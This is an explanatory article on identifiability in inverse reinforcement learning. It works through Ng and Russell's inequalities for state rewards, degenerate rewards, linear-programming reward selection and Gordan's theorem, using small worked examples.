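# Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning: when rewards on states alone cannot single out an optimal policy

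## What does inverse reinforcement learning try to recover, and from what?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward, a number that scores each step the agent takes, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time. In the inverse problem, an observer watches an agent that already behaves well by its own standards, such as a driver choosing roads or a bee choosing flowers, and tries to work out which reward would make this behaviour the best available.

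Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) state in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about an agent's optimal behaviour does not determine its reward. An unknown quantity is identifiable when unlimited observations would leave only one possible value for it. The question of how far rewards are identifiable, and what it takes to make them so, goes back to the control engineering of the 1960s.

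### Origins and purposes

Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, started from an optimal policy and the constraints of a control problem, and looked for the criterion functions that lead to that policy. They found methods for solving some simple cases. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the problem for linear systems in almost the same words, asking for all the performance indices for which a given control law is optimal. For systems with a single control variable and a quadratic loss, he derived explicit conditions for a given control law to be optimal.

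Engineers still call this inverse optimal control, the name preferred in the lecture notes *an invitation to imitation*. The older name is arguably more accurate, because "reinforcement learning" suggests trial and error in an unfamiliar environment, while the basic inverse problem assumes the environment is known and only the reward must be inferred.

Economists took up the problem to predict choices under conditions not yet observed. Cao and colleagues trace this work through Keeney and Raiffa (1976), who studied static choices, to Sargent (1978), who studied labour decisions over time. It led to structural estimation, a method that infers people's preferences from their past choices and then computes what the same people would do if circumstances changed. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the method with Danish car taxes.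 Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that past purchases alone give almost no evidence of what Danes would do under a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate other rates. In the simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol left most citizens better off, raised more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

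The two traditions developed separately but arrived at much the same mathematics. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that a framework the economist John Rust published in 1994 gives the same formula for an agent's action probabilities as a family of machine learning methods, although the two derivations have nothing in common.

In machine learning, the problem goes back to Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). Russell suggested it as a way to build computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand, according to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The founding technical paper, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), characterised all the rewards on states under which a given policy is optimal and proposed algorithms for choosing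 among them.

The abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives two purposes for the method. One is apprenticeship learning, in which a machine acquires a skill by inferring a competent demonstrator's reward and then optimising it. The other is scientific, to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. For apprenticeship, a machine could instead copy the demonstrator's actions without inferring a reward. Ng and Russell argued for using the reward because it is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. The *Survey* explains that a small change in the environment, such as noisier movements, can make a copied policy useless, whereas the reward still describes the task and the machine can compute a new policy from it.

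That argument depends on the inferred reward being right, or close enough. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observes that how closely the reward must match the demonstrator's real motives depends on its use. The match matters when the aim is to learn what a person prefers, but not when the reward is used only to improve imitation. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of serves both purposes to some extent. Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips on Google Maps, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality worldwide by 16 to 24 per cent.

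### Environments and policies

To ask precisely what behaviour reveals, one needs a model of behaviour. The standard one is the Markov decision process. Leave the reward out of it, and what remains is the environment, which consists of

- a set of states, the situations in which the agent can find itself;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance that the next state is $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$;
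- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, which says how much a reward loses in weight for each step of delay.

Both sets are finite here. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The successor distribution of a state-action pair gives the probabilities of all possible next states.

A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, in each state. It is deterministic if it always picks one action per state. (Economists who read this literature have to adjust, since in economics a "policy" is something a government does.)

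An environment with two states, 1 and 2, and two actions, "stay" and "switch", is enough to show most of what matters. "Stay" always keeps the agent where it is, and "switch" always moves it to the other state. The discount factor is 0.9. Choosing one action for each state gives four deterministic policies: always stay, always switch, go to state 2 and remain there, and go to state 1 and remain there.

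### Values and optimal policies

Suppose now that the agent receives a reward $R(s,a)$ at every step. The value of a policy $\pi$ from state $s$ is the expected sum of the rewards to come, each one discounted by its delay:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \dots \,\right], \qquad s_0 = s.$$

The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ answers a slightly different question, namely what the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ now, whatever the policy recommends, and follows $\pi$ from the next step on:

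$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

For a deterministic policy, putting the policy's own action into this formula gives back its value, $V^\pi(s) = Q^\pi(s,\pi(s))$. This is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. There is one such equation per state, and together they form a linear system with exactly one solution. If the agent instead takes the best action at every step, the values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation

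$$V(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \right],$$

in which $V$ without a superscript stands for the best value that any policy can reach from $s$. The bracket is the optimal action value $Q(s,a)$. This equation, too, has exactly one solution. The reason, which Rawat and Rust set out, is that the right-hand side is a contraction. If two people start with different guesses for $V$ and each puts their guess into the right-hand side, the largest difference between the two results is at most $\gamma$ times the largest difference between the guesses. Repeating the step squeezes all guesses towards a single answer.

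A policy is optimal if it achieves $V(s)$ from every state $s$, which happens exactly when every action it takes has the highest $Q$ in its state. If two actions tie for the highest $Q$ in some state, an optimal agent can take either one or choose between them at random, so there are many optimal policies. A reward singles out a deterministic policy, making it the only optimal one, when the policy's action in every state has a strictly higher $Q$ than every alternative.

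In the two-state environment, let the reward be 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, whatever the agent does there. The agent collects the reward of the state it is in and then moves. State 2 is the only place with anything to gain, so the agent should go there and remain. Remaining there yields 1 now, 0.9 next, then 0.81 and so on:

$$V(2) = 1 + 0.9\,V(2), \quad \text{so } V(2) = 10; \qquad V(1) = 0 + 0.9\,V(2) = 9.$$

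The action values confirm the guess. In state 1, switching is worth 9 and staying $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$. In state 2, staying is worth 10, and switching $1 + 0.9 \times 9 = 9.1$. The better action wins by 0.9 in both states, so the reward singles out the policy "switch in 1, stay in 2". These are the values of all four deterministic policies:

| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | Value from state 1 | Value from state 2 |
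|---|---|---|---|
| stay | stay | 0 | 10 |
| stay | switch | 0 | 1 |
| switch | stay | 9 | 10 |
| switch | switch | 4.74 | 5.26 |

The first row shows why optimality is defined as doing best from every starting state. An agent that always stays earns as much reward as possible if it starts in state 2, but none if it starts in state 1.

### What a reward can depend on

The reward in this example depended only on where the agent was, but papers differ in what they let the reward depend on. A state reward $R(s)$ depends only on the current state, while a state-action reward $R(s,a)$ can also depend on what the agent does there. A reward $R(s,s')$ depends on the current state and the next one, and $R(s,a,s')$ depends on both states and the action. For a driver, a state reward could express a dislike of being on the motorway, but a dislike of braking hard while on it would require a state-action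 reward. A reward $R(s,s')$ could penalise crossing a particular bridge. Ng and Russell used $R(s)$, Cao and colleagues used $R(s,a)$, and Skalse used $R(s,a,s')$.

Some domains allow more reward functions than others. In the two-state environment, a state reward consists of two numbers and a state-action reward consists of four. A reward on moves also consists of four numbers, and in this environment it is equivalent to a state-action reward because each action leads to a different next state. For example, rewarding the move from state 1 to state 2 is the same as rewarding switching in state 1. A reward on moves is less expressive than a state-action reward when two actions in a state have the same distribution over next states, because it cannot distinguish between them.

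The widest domain looks as if it should be the most expressive, but Cao and colleagues note that in a fixed environment it adds nothing to $R(s,a)$. An agent that maximises expected reward cares only about the average over next states,

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, R(s,a,s'),$$

so for any reward on triples there is a state-action reward with the same value for every policy. The transition probabilities appear in that average, however. Change them, and the same $R(s,a,s')$ averages out to a different $R(s,a)$. Skalse argues that an analysis in terms of triples for this reason brings out structure that the narrower domains hide.

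Going from $R(s,a)$ to $R(s)$, however, loses something even in a fixed environment. A state reward is the same for every action available in the state, so it drops out when the agent compares them, leaving only the comparison of where the actions lead. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write out this step line by line. In the example, in state 1, switching beats staying by $0.9 \times (V(2) - V(1)) = 0.9 \times (10 - 9)$, and the reward of state 1 enters that figure only through the values.

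### The inverse problem, and two questions about uniqueness

Given the environment and a policy, the inverse problem is to find a reward $R$ under which the policy is optimal in every state. The observer knows the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and what the agent does in each state, and lacks only $R$.

Real data give the observer less than this. They come as trajectories, records of the states an agent passed through and the actions it took, and the last of Ng and Russell's three algorithms deals with that case. In the two-state environment, an agent that follows "switch in 1, stay in 2" from state 1 switches once and then stays for ever. Its trajectory shows the whole policy but not what "stay" would have done in state 1 or "switch" in state 2, so the observer has to know the transition probabilities from somewhere else. Cao and colleagues avoid this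 difficulty by studying entropy-regularised agents, which take every action with positive probability, so a long enough record reveals both the policy and the environment (provided that the agent can get from any state to any other). The idealised problem is still useful, because any ambiguity that remains when the observer knows the policy perfectly can't be removed by watching the agent for longer in the same environment.

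Two questions about uniqueness arise here, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

The first question is whether a reward has only one optimal policy. The reward with $R(1)=0$ and $R(2)=1$ does, while the reward that is zero in both states makes all four deterministic policies optimal.

The second question is whether only one reward explains a given policy. More than one explains "switch in 1, stay in 2", since the reward with $R(1)=0$ and $R(2)=2$ also singles it out, as does the one with $R(1)=-3$ and $R(2)=5$.

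The all-zero reward makes the two problems easy to confuse because it is an example of both. Every policy is optimal under it, so it doesn't single one out, and it is also one of the many rewards that fit the observed policy. Ng and Russell used the word "degeneracy" for the existence of a large set of rewards under which the observed policy is optimal. Their remedy was to prefer a reward that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from its rivals. In the two-state environment, that preference rules out the all-zero reward, but it gives no reason to believe that the agent's reward was $R(2)=1$ rather than $R(2)=2$.

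## Which state rewards make an observed policy optimal?

For a deterministic policy in a known environment, the state rewards that make the policy optimal are the solutions of a finite list of linear inequalities. Ng and Russell proved this in 2000 and built their algorithms around it. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) cites the result as Theorem 3 of their paper. The proof is a few lines of algebra, in which the reward of the current state cancels.

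### The theorem and its proof

Let $R$ be the column of rewards for states 1 to $n$. For each action $a$, let $P_a$ be the square table whose row $s$ gives the probability of each next state when $a$ is taken in state $s$. We relabel the actions in each state separately so that $a_1$ is always the action the policy takes there. This doesn't change the environment, and it lets one table, $P_{a_1}$, describe every move the policy makes. For the policy "switch in 1, stay in 2" in the two-state environment, $a_1$ means "switch" in state 1 and "stay" in state 2, and $a_2$ means the other action in each state.

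The theorem is that the policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action $a$,

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\succeq 0$ means that every entry of the resulting column is at least 0.

The proof starts from the value of the policy. The Bellman equations for a fixed policy, one per state, become a single equation between columns:

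$$V^\pi = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V^\pi, \quad \text{so } (I - \gamma P_{a_1}) V^\pi = R, \quad \text{so } V^\pi = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R.$$

The inverse exists because $\gamma$ is less than 1. It equals the sum $I + \gamma P_{a_1} + \gamma^2 P_{a_1}^2 + \dots$, whose terms shrink towards zero. The entry in row $s$ and column $s'$ of this sum is the expected discounted number of steps that an agent starting in $s$ spends in $s'$. $V^\pi$ is therefore the reward in each state times the expected discounted time spent there, summed over all states.

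Next comes the test for optimality. A policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it pays, that is, when $Q^\pi(s,a_1) \ge Q^\pi(s,a)$ for every state $s$ and action $a$. If these inequalities hold, $V^\pi$ satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, and since that equation has only one solution, $V^\pi$ is the best value any policy can reach. If one of them fails, the agent can do better by taking the other action once and then returning to the policy, so the policy was not optimal. Written out, the inequality is

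$$R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a_1)\, V^\pi(s') \;\ge\; R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^\pi(s').$$

This is where $R(s)$, which stands on both sides, cancels. With a state-action reward, the left side would begin with $R(s,a_1)$ and the right side with $R(s,a)$, and the two would stay in the comparison. Dividing what is left by $\gamma$ gives, for all states at once,

$$P_{a_1} V^\pi \succeq P_a V^\pi,$$

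and putting in the formula for $V^\pi$ gives the theorem. The division requires $\gamma$ to be greater than 0. An agent with $\gamma = 0$ ignores the future, so under a state reward it has no reason to prefer any action to any other, and every policy is optimal.

In the two-state environment, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and the policy "switch in 1, stay in 2", the tables are

$$P_{a_1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P_{a_2} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad (I - 0.9\,P_{a_1})^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 9 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

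An agent that starts in state 1 spends one step there and then a discounted total of 9 steps in state 2, which is the first row of the inverse. An agent that starts in state 2 spends all 10 of its discounted steps there. Multiplying out,

$$(P_{a_1} - P_{a_2})(I - 0.9\,P_{a_1})^{-1} R = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} R(1) \\ R(2) \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} R(2) - R(1) \\ R(2) - R(1) \end{pmatrix}.$$

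Both rows give the same condition, $R(2) \ge R(1)$, so going to state 2 and staying there is optimal whenever the reward in state 2 is at least the reward in state 1. With $R(1)$ on the horizontal axis and $R(2)$ on the vertical axis, the feasible reward set is the diagonal and everything above it.

In general, $n$ states and $k$ actions give $n(k-1)$ inequalities, each requiring a weighted sum of the rewards to be at least 0. Multiplying a solution by a positive number or adding two solutions gives another solution. The feasible set is therefore a cone with its tip at the zero reward, and the policy alone cannot determine the scale of the reward.

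### The strict version

The theorem permits ties. Under a reward that satisfies an inequality with equality, the observed policy is optimal, but so is a policy that takes the other action in that state. To make the observed policy the only optimal one, the reward has to satisfy every inequality strictly:

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succ 0 \quad \text{for every } a \ne a_1.$$

The proof carries over with little change, since a policy is uniquely optimal exactly when its action in every state is strictly better than every alternative. In the two-state example, the strict condition is $R(2) > R(1)$, which removes only the diagonal $R(1) = R(2)$ from the feasible set.

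*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (2021) uses only this strict form and extends it to continuous states. The tables $P_a$ then become matrices with infinitely many rows and columns, so computations have to use a finite corner of each one. Whether the number of states is finite or infinite, the weak inequalities always have solutions, but the strict ones have none for some policies.

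### Degenerate rewards

The weak inequalities always have solutions because any constant reward, including $R = 0$, satisfies them. If every state has reward $c$, then every state has value $c/(1-\gamma)$, so it makes no difference where an action leads and each inequality becomes $0 \ge 0$. A constant reward therefore makes every policy optimal in every environment. Adding a constant to any other reward also leaves the inequalities unchanged, because it changes the value of every state by the same amount.

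*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) calls a reward degenerate when it fails to separate the expert's policy from others, and gives $R = 0$ as an example. It suggests using a second policy known to be bad, such as choosing actions at random, to pick out a reward that does separate the expert's policy. Random choice is unlikely to be optimal unless all actions have the same expected reward. In the paper's experiments, a few trajectories from the bad policy were enough to recover a non-degenerate reward.

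The feasible set is so large because a policy shows which action the agent likes best in each state but not by how much. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with an observer who knows the agent's preferences completely, as a utility $U(s,a)$ for every state and action. Given a discount factor, that observer can recover a unique state-action reward by subtracting the discounted expected utility of the next state from $U(s,a)$. Ng and Russell's theorem yields a set of rewards because it starts from partially specified preferences.

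### Choosing one reward by linear programming

An algorithm that has to return a single reward needs a rule for choosing from the set. Ng and Russell turned their preference for wide separation into a formula. For each state, take the gap between the expected value of the next state under $a_1$ and under the best alternative, then add up these gaps over all states. Subtract a penalty on the size of the rewards, and maximise:

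$$\text{maximise} \quad \sum_{s} \min_{a \ne a_1} \Big[ (P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \Big]_s \;-\; \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|$$

$$\text{subject to the theorem's inequalities and } |R(s)| \le R_{\max} \text{ in every state.}$$

The minimum picks out the gap to the best alternative action in each state. The difference in $Q$ is $\gamma$ times this gap, so omitting $\gamma$ only rescales $\lambda$. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give a variant that sums the gaps to all the alternatives, so a large gap to a very bad action can make up for a zero gap to the second-best one.

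The gaps grow in proportion to the reward, so without the bound $R_{\max}$ the sum could increase forever. The L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the rewards, tends to set many rewards to exactly zero and leave a few large ones, in line with the idea that a simple explanation rewards only a few states. The factor $\lambda$ sets how much weight simplicity gets relative to large gaps.

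The problem is a linear program, which means maximising a linear expression under linear inequalities. The minimum is not linear, but it can be replaced by one extra variable per state that may not exceed any of that state's gaps. The absolute values can be replaced in a similar way. Standard software then finds the best solution quickly, without the risk of stopping at a local optimum, a solution that is only better than those near it. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, give this as their reason for returning to the method after 25 years. They argue that most later methods have to search for a local optimum and may not converge.

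For the two-state example with rewards between −1 and 1, the expression to maximise is

$$2\,\big(R(2) - R(1)\big) - \lambda\,\big(|R(1)| + |R(2)|\big).$$

Raising $R(2)$ above zero by one unit adds 2 to the objective and subtracts $\lambda$ through the penalty, and so does lowering $R(1)$ below zero by one unit. If $\lambda$ is less than 2, both changes improve the objective all the way to the bound, and the program returns $R(1) = -1$, $R(2) = 1$. If $\lambda$ is greater than 2, both changes make it worse, and the program returns zero, the degenerate reward it was meant to avoid. Neither case gives a sparse, nonzero reward. At $\lambda = 2$ exactly, every reward with $R(1) \le 0 \le R(2)$ within the bounds is equally good, including $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and zero, so the program has no unique solution.

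Zhu and colleagues prove that such a threshold always exists and give a formula for it. When each state has only one alternative action, the summed gap is a fixed weighted sum of the rewards, and the threshold is the largest absolute weight. In the example the weights are −2 and 2, so the threshold is 2. The zero reward is optimal when $\lambda$ is at or above the threshold. They recommend finding the threshold by bisection and setting $\lambda$ just below it to get the simplest nonzero reward.

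The rule has a further weakness, which takes four states to see. Suppose each state has two actions, and every action leads to one state for certain:

| State | The observed policy goes to | The alternative goes to | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | $R(3) - R(1)$ |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | $R(3) - R(2)$ |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | $R(3) - R(1)$ |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | $R(1) - R(2)$ |

The policy is the only optimal one whenever $R(3) > R(1) > R(2)$, so suitable rewards are easy to find. But the gaps add up to $3R(3) - R(1) - 2R(2)$, and in this sum a low $R(1)$ counts in favour of a reward, even though it narrows the gap in state 4. With rewards between −1 and 1, the program returns the following:

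| Penalty $\lambda$ | Reward in states 1, 2, 3, 4 | Is the observed policy the only optimal one? |
|---|---|---|
| between 0 and 1 | −1, −1, 1, 0 | no, the actions tie in state 4 |
| between 1 and 2 | 0, −1, 1, 0 | yes |
| between 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | no, the actions tie in state 4 |
| above 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | no, the actions tie everywhere |

Maximising the sum of the gaps can thus leave one state with a gap of zero to widen the gaps elsewhere, depending on $\lambda$. A penalty just below the threshold of 3 gives the sparsest nonzero reward in the table, but under that reward the agent in state 4 has no reason to prefer the action it took. Checking that the policy beats random choice wouldn't reveal this, because the policy does beat random choice under the reward (0, 0, 1, 0). To ensure that the observed policy is the only optimal one, an observer has to put the strict inequalities into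 the program, for example by requiring every gap to exceed some small positive number.

### The grid worlds

Ng and Russell first tried the program on a 5 by 5 grid. Shaz-5 describes the design in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a public code repository that reimplements their experiments. The agent starts in the lower left corner and heads for the upper right, where it stays for good. It can move in the four compass directions, but with 30 per cent probability it moves in a random direction instead of the chosen one. The program receives the optimal policy and the transition probabilities. There are 25 unknown rewards, and each square has three alternatives to the optimal action, so the theorem gives 75 inequalities. In the version that The Gradient shows, only one square has a reward, and the recovered reward becomes simpler as the penalty rises. In Shaz-5's own run, the recovered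 reward came close to the true one, though the description includes no measure of the difference.

Zhu and colleagues report results for a larger grid of 16 by 16 squares, with a fifth action, "stay", and a 10 per cent chance of a random move. With $\lambda$ set to 2 and the bound set to 100, the program ran in 1.65 seconds. The cosine similarity between the true and recovered rewards, which is 1 when the two are proportional, was 0.85. This measure suits the problem poorly, because adding a constant to a reward changes the similarity but not the behaviour that the reward explains.

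Zhu and colleagues also computed an optimal policy for the recovered reward. It matched the original in 94 per cent of the squares and differed in about 15. The program's constraints make the original policy optimal under any reward it returns, so the differences probably come from ties, as in state 4 above. The original action was still among the best in those squares, but the planner could choose another that was equally good.

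### Large state spaces

A list with one reward per state is of no use for a car whose position and speed vary continuously. For such cases Ng and Russell's second algorithm builds the reward from a fixed set of features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$, which are known functions of the state, and looks only for their weights:

$$R(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \alpha_i\, \phi_i(s).$$

The value function is linear in the reward, so if $V_i^\pi$ is the policy's value when $\phi_i$ is the whole reward, then $V^\pi = \alpha_1 V_1^\pi + \dots + \alpha_d V_d^\pi$. Each inequality in the theorem is therefore linear in the weights $\alpha_i$, and linear programming still applies.

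There are now infinitely many inequalities, at least one for each state, so the slides from Brown University describe imposing them only at a sample of states. The features may also be unable to express any non-degenerate reward that makes the observed policy optimal, so the program penalises violations of the inequalities instead of requiring them to hold. Ng and Russell left positive gaps unchanged and doubled negative ones. A bound on the weights replaces the bound on the reward.

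Ng and Russell tested this version on the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to reach the top of a hill. The true reward is −1 for every step until the car arrives, without discounting. The state consists of position and velocity, but the inferred reward could depend only on position, through 26 bell-shaped features. They modelled the car's movements on a grid of 120 positions by 120 velocities and imposed the inequalities at 5,000 sampled states. Shaz-5, using features of the same kind, reports a reward that captures the structure of the true one. The true reward is constant except at the goal, so the task mainly tests whether the method can find the goal.

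### Sampled trajectories

The third algorithm does without full knowledge of the policy. The observer has only recorded trajectories, together with a simulator in which to try out other policies. Instead of comparing actions in every state, the algorithm compares the values of whole policies from the starting state. The Gradient sets out the procedure:

1. Begin with random weights for the features and one randomly generated policy as a candidate.
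2. Estimate the value of the observed policy and of each candidate from the starting state, by averaging over many trials.
3. Use linear programming to find the weights that put the observed policy as far ahead of the candidates as possible.
4. Compute an optimal policy for the new reward with ordinary reinforcement learning, add it to the candidates, and return to step 2. Stop after a set number of rounds.

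Each round thus looks for a reward that favours the expert and then for the policy that does best under that reward. If each state in the two-state environment has its own feature, the weights are $R(1)$ and $R(2)$. Starting in state 1, the observed policy spends 1 discounted step there and 9 in state 2. If the first candidate is "always stay", it spends all 10 steps in state 1, and the observed policy's return is higher by $9R(2) - 9R(1)$. With weights between −1 and 1, this difference is largest at $(-1, 1)$. The observed policy is the best one for that reward, so the search ends.

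If the agent instead starts in state 2, the observed policy and "always stay" both keep it there forever, so no reward makes one better than the other. The recordings contain no evidence about what the agent would do in state 1, so the algorithm cannot infer it.

Ng and Russell tried this algorithm on a continuous version of the small grid. According to Shaz-5, the agent moves around a unit square, each action moves it 0.2 in the chosen direction with some noise, and the true reward is 1 in the corner where both coordinates are at least 0.8 and 0 elsewhere. The algorithm used sums of two-dimensional bell-shaped features and produced what Shaz-5 calls reasonable solutions.

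The Brown slides describe the method as neither very practical nor very efficient, but still an important first step. It takes a lot of computation because every round involves solving a new reinforcement learning problem and running more simulations. Zhu and colleagues raise another problem, which faster computers would not solve. People and animals often pursue one goal after another, and if the program has to treat the whole record as coming from a single optimal policy, the constraints may leave only the zero reward.

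To fix this, they split the record into stretches and, for each stretch, apply the inequalities only to the states visited in it. They tested this on a simulated snake chasing food around a 48 by 48 grid, with 2,022 actions and 48 changes in the food's position. The square with the highest inferred reward was always the one with the food. The test was fairly easy, though, because they gave the program the times when the food moved and used only the top square from each inferred reward.

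### What the margin rule assumes

The observed policy determines the sign of each gap but not its size. Choosing the reward with the largest total gap therefore means assuming that the agent cares about its choices as strongly as the bounds allow. A driver who slightly prefers the motorway and one who detests side roads may take exactly the same route, and the program would assign both a reward that reflects the stronger preference. Because the sum is unweighted, a state the agent rarely enters also counts as much as one it passes through every day.

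The limits on the reward are also assumptions. Zhu and colleagues mention that an observer who knows the rewards are non-negative can replace the lower bound with 0. In the two-state environment, this changes the answer from $(-1, 1)$ to $(0, 1)$ for every penalty below 2, although the agent's behaviour is the same. The L1 penalty makes zero the default reward for an unremarkable state, but behaviour cannot show where zero lies, because adding a constant to every state's reward never affects which policies are optimal.

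In the two-state environment, the non-degenerate rewards that fit the policy differ only in scale and zero point, which can fairly be treated as conventions. In the four-state environment, the rewards that fit can differ in other ways. For example, (0.9, −1, 1, 0) and (−0.9, −1, 1, 0) both make the observed policy the only optimal one, but state 1 is almost as good as state 3 under the first and almost as bad as state 2 under the second. Agents with these two rewards behave in the same way, so the program receives the same input and returns the same answer for both. Whatever the value of $\lambda$, that answer is badly wrong for at least one of them.

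According to *Inverse optimal control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, many methods of this kind, including Ng and Russell's, aim to recover only the policy, because a continuum of cost functions fits any given policy. Zhu and colleagues, however, intend their program to find the unknown reward. They recommend it on the grounds of reproducibility for psychology and neuroscience, where later experiments may build on the result. The program does help with reproducibility, since two laboratories with the same data and settings will at least reach equally good solutions. But both would reach the wrong reward if the animal's real preferences were not the ones with the widest margins.

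Ng and Russell were more modest, calling their selection rules "natural heuristics" in the abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. According to The Gradient, they expected other useful heuristics to exist. Ng soon turned to a goal that doesn't depend on finding the right reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that an algorithm can produce a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's, measured by the expert's unknown reward, even if it never recovers that reward.

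## When can no state reward make the policy the only optimal one?

The reward for the current state is the same whichever action the agent takes, so a state reward cannot separate two actions that lead to the same next state. A policy also cannot be the only optimal one if its choices conflict, as when one requires state 2 to be worth more than state 1 and another requires the opposite. A single exact condition covers both cases, and a computer can check it for any policy in a finite environment.

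The inequalities behind the condition come from Ng and Russell. In *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, Batra (2026) traces the study of such regions of rewards, one for each policy, back to Smallwood (1966). The theorem that turns the inequalities into a test dates from 1873. Here we combine the two and derive the graph test, the linear program and the counts of policies. The steps are short and probably not new.

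### What each choice demands

Take a state $s$ and an action $a$ that the policy $\pi$ rejects there. Subtract the successor distribution of the rejected action from that of the chosen one:

$$d_{s,a} = P(\cdot \mid s, \pi(s)) - P(\cdot \mid s, a).$$

The result is a row of $n$ numbers that add up to zero. It is positive for states that the chosen action makes more likely and negative for states that it makes less likely. Once $R(s)$ has cancelled, the chosen action is strictly better than $a$ exactly when

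$$d_{s,a} V^\pi = \sum_{s'} \big[ P(s' \mid s,\pi(s)) - P(s' \mid s,a) \big]\, V^\pi(s') > 0.$$

These are conditions on the values, whereas the observer is looking for a reward. But for a fixed policy, the reward and the values determine each other. The reward gives the values through the Bellman equations, and the same equations, read backwards, give the reward:

$$R(s) = V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\, V(s').$$

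For any $V$, this formula gives a state reward under which the policy has the values $V$. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves the related fact that two different state rewards never have the same optimal values.

So the observer can choose the values freely and work out the reward afterwards. A state reward singles out $\pi$ exactly when some list of values $V$ satisfies

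$$d_{s,a} V > 0 \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every } a \ne \pi(s).$$

For a state reward to make the policy the only optimal one, it must be possible to assign each state a value so that the policy's action always gives a higher expected value for the next state than any other action.

The condition does not contain the discount factor $\gamma$, so if no state reward singles out the policy at one value of $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, none does at any other. For a fixed reward, the best policy often does depend on $\gamma$. For example, an agent choosing between a reward of 0.5 on the next step and a reward of 1 on the step after takes the smaller one if $\gamma$ is below 0.5 and the larger one if it is above. But here the reward can change with $\gamma$. A more patient agent may need a different reward to follow the same policy, and the formula for $R$ gives that reward.

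### Gordan's theorem

The question is now whether a finite list of strict linear inequalities has a solution, which the German mathematician Paul Gordan answered in 1873. His theorem concerns any finite list of vectors $d_1, \dots, d_m$ of the same length. Exactly one of the following is true:

- there is a vector $V$ with $d_i V > 0$ for every $i$;
- there are weights $w_1, \dots, w_m$, none negative and not all zero, with $w_1 d_1 + \dots + w_m d_m = 0$.

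Both cannot be true at once. If they were, the weighted sum of the products $d_i V$ would be positive, because every product is positive and at least one weight is. But the weighted sum of the $d_i$ is the zero vector, so the weighted sum of the products would also be zero.

We can show that one of them must be true using the weighted averages of the vectors, which form a solid shape with flat sides (in two dimensions, a polygon). If the shape contains the origin, some weighted average is zero, and its weights are the ones the theorem describes. If it does not, we take $V$ to be the point of the shape nearest the origin. The line from $V$ to any $d_i$ stays inside the shape, so moving along it cannot bring us closer to the origin. The dot product of $d_i$ and $V$ is therefore at least the squared length of $V$, which is positive.

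Applied to the differences, the theorem says that no state reward singles out the policy exactly when there are weights $w(s,a)$ on the rejected actions, none negative and not all zero, such that

$$\sum_{s,\,a \ne \pi(s)} w(s,a)\, P(\cdot \mid s,\pi(s)) \;=\; \sum_{s,\,a \ne \pi(s)} w(s,a)\, P(\cdot \mid s,a).$$

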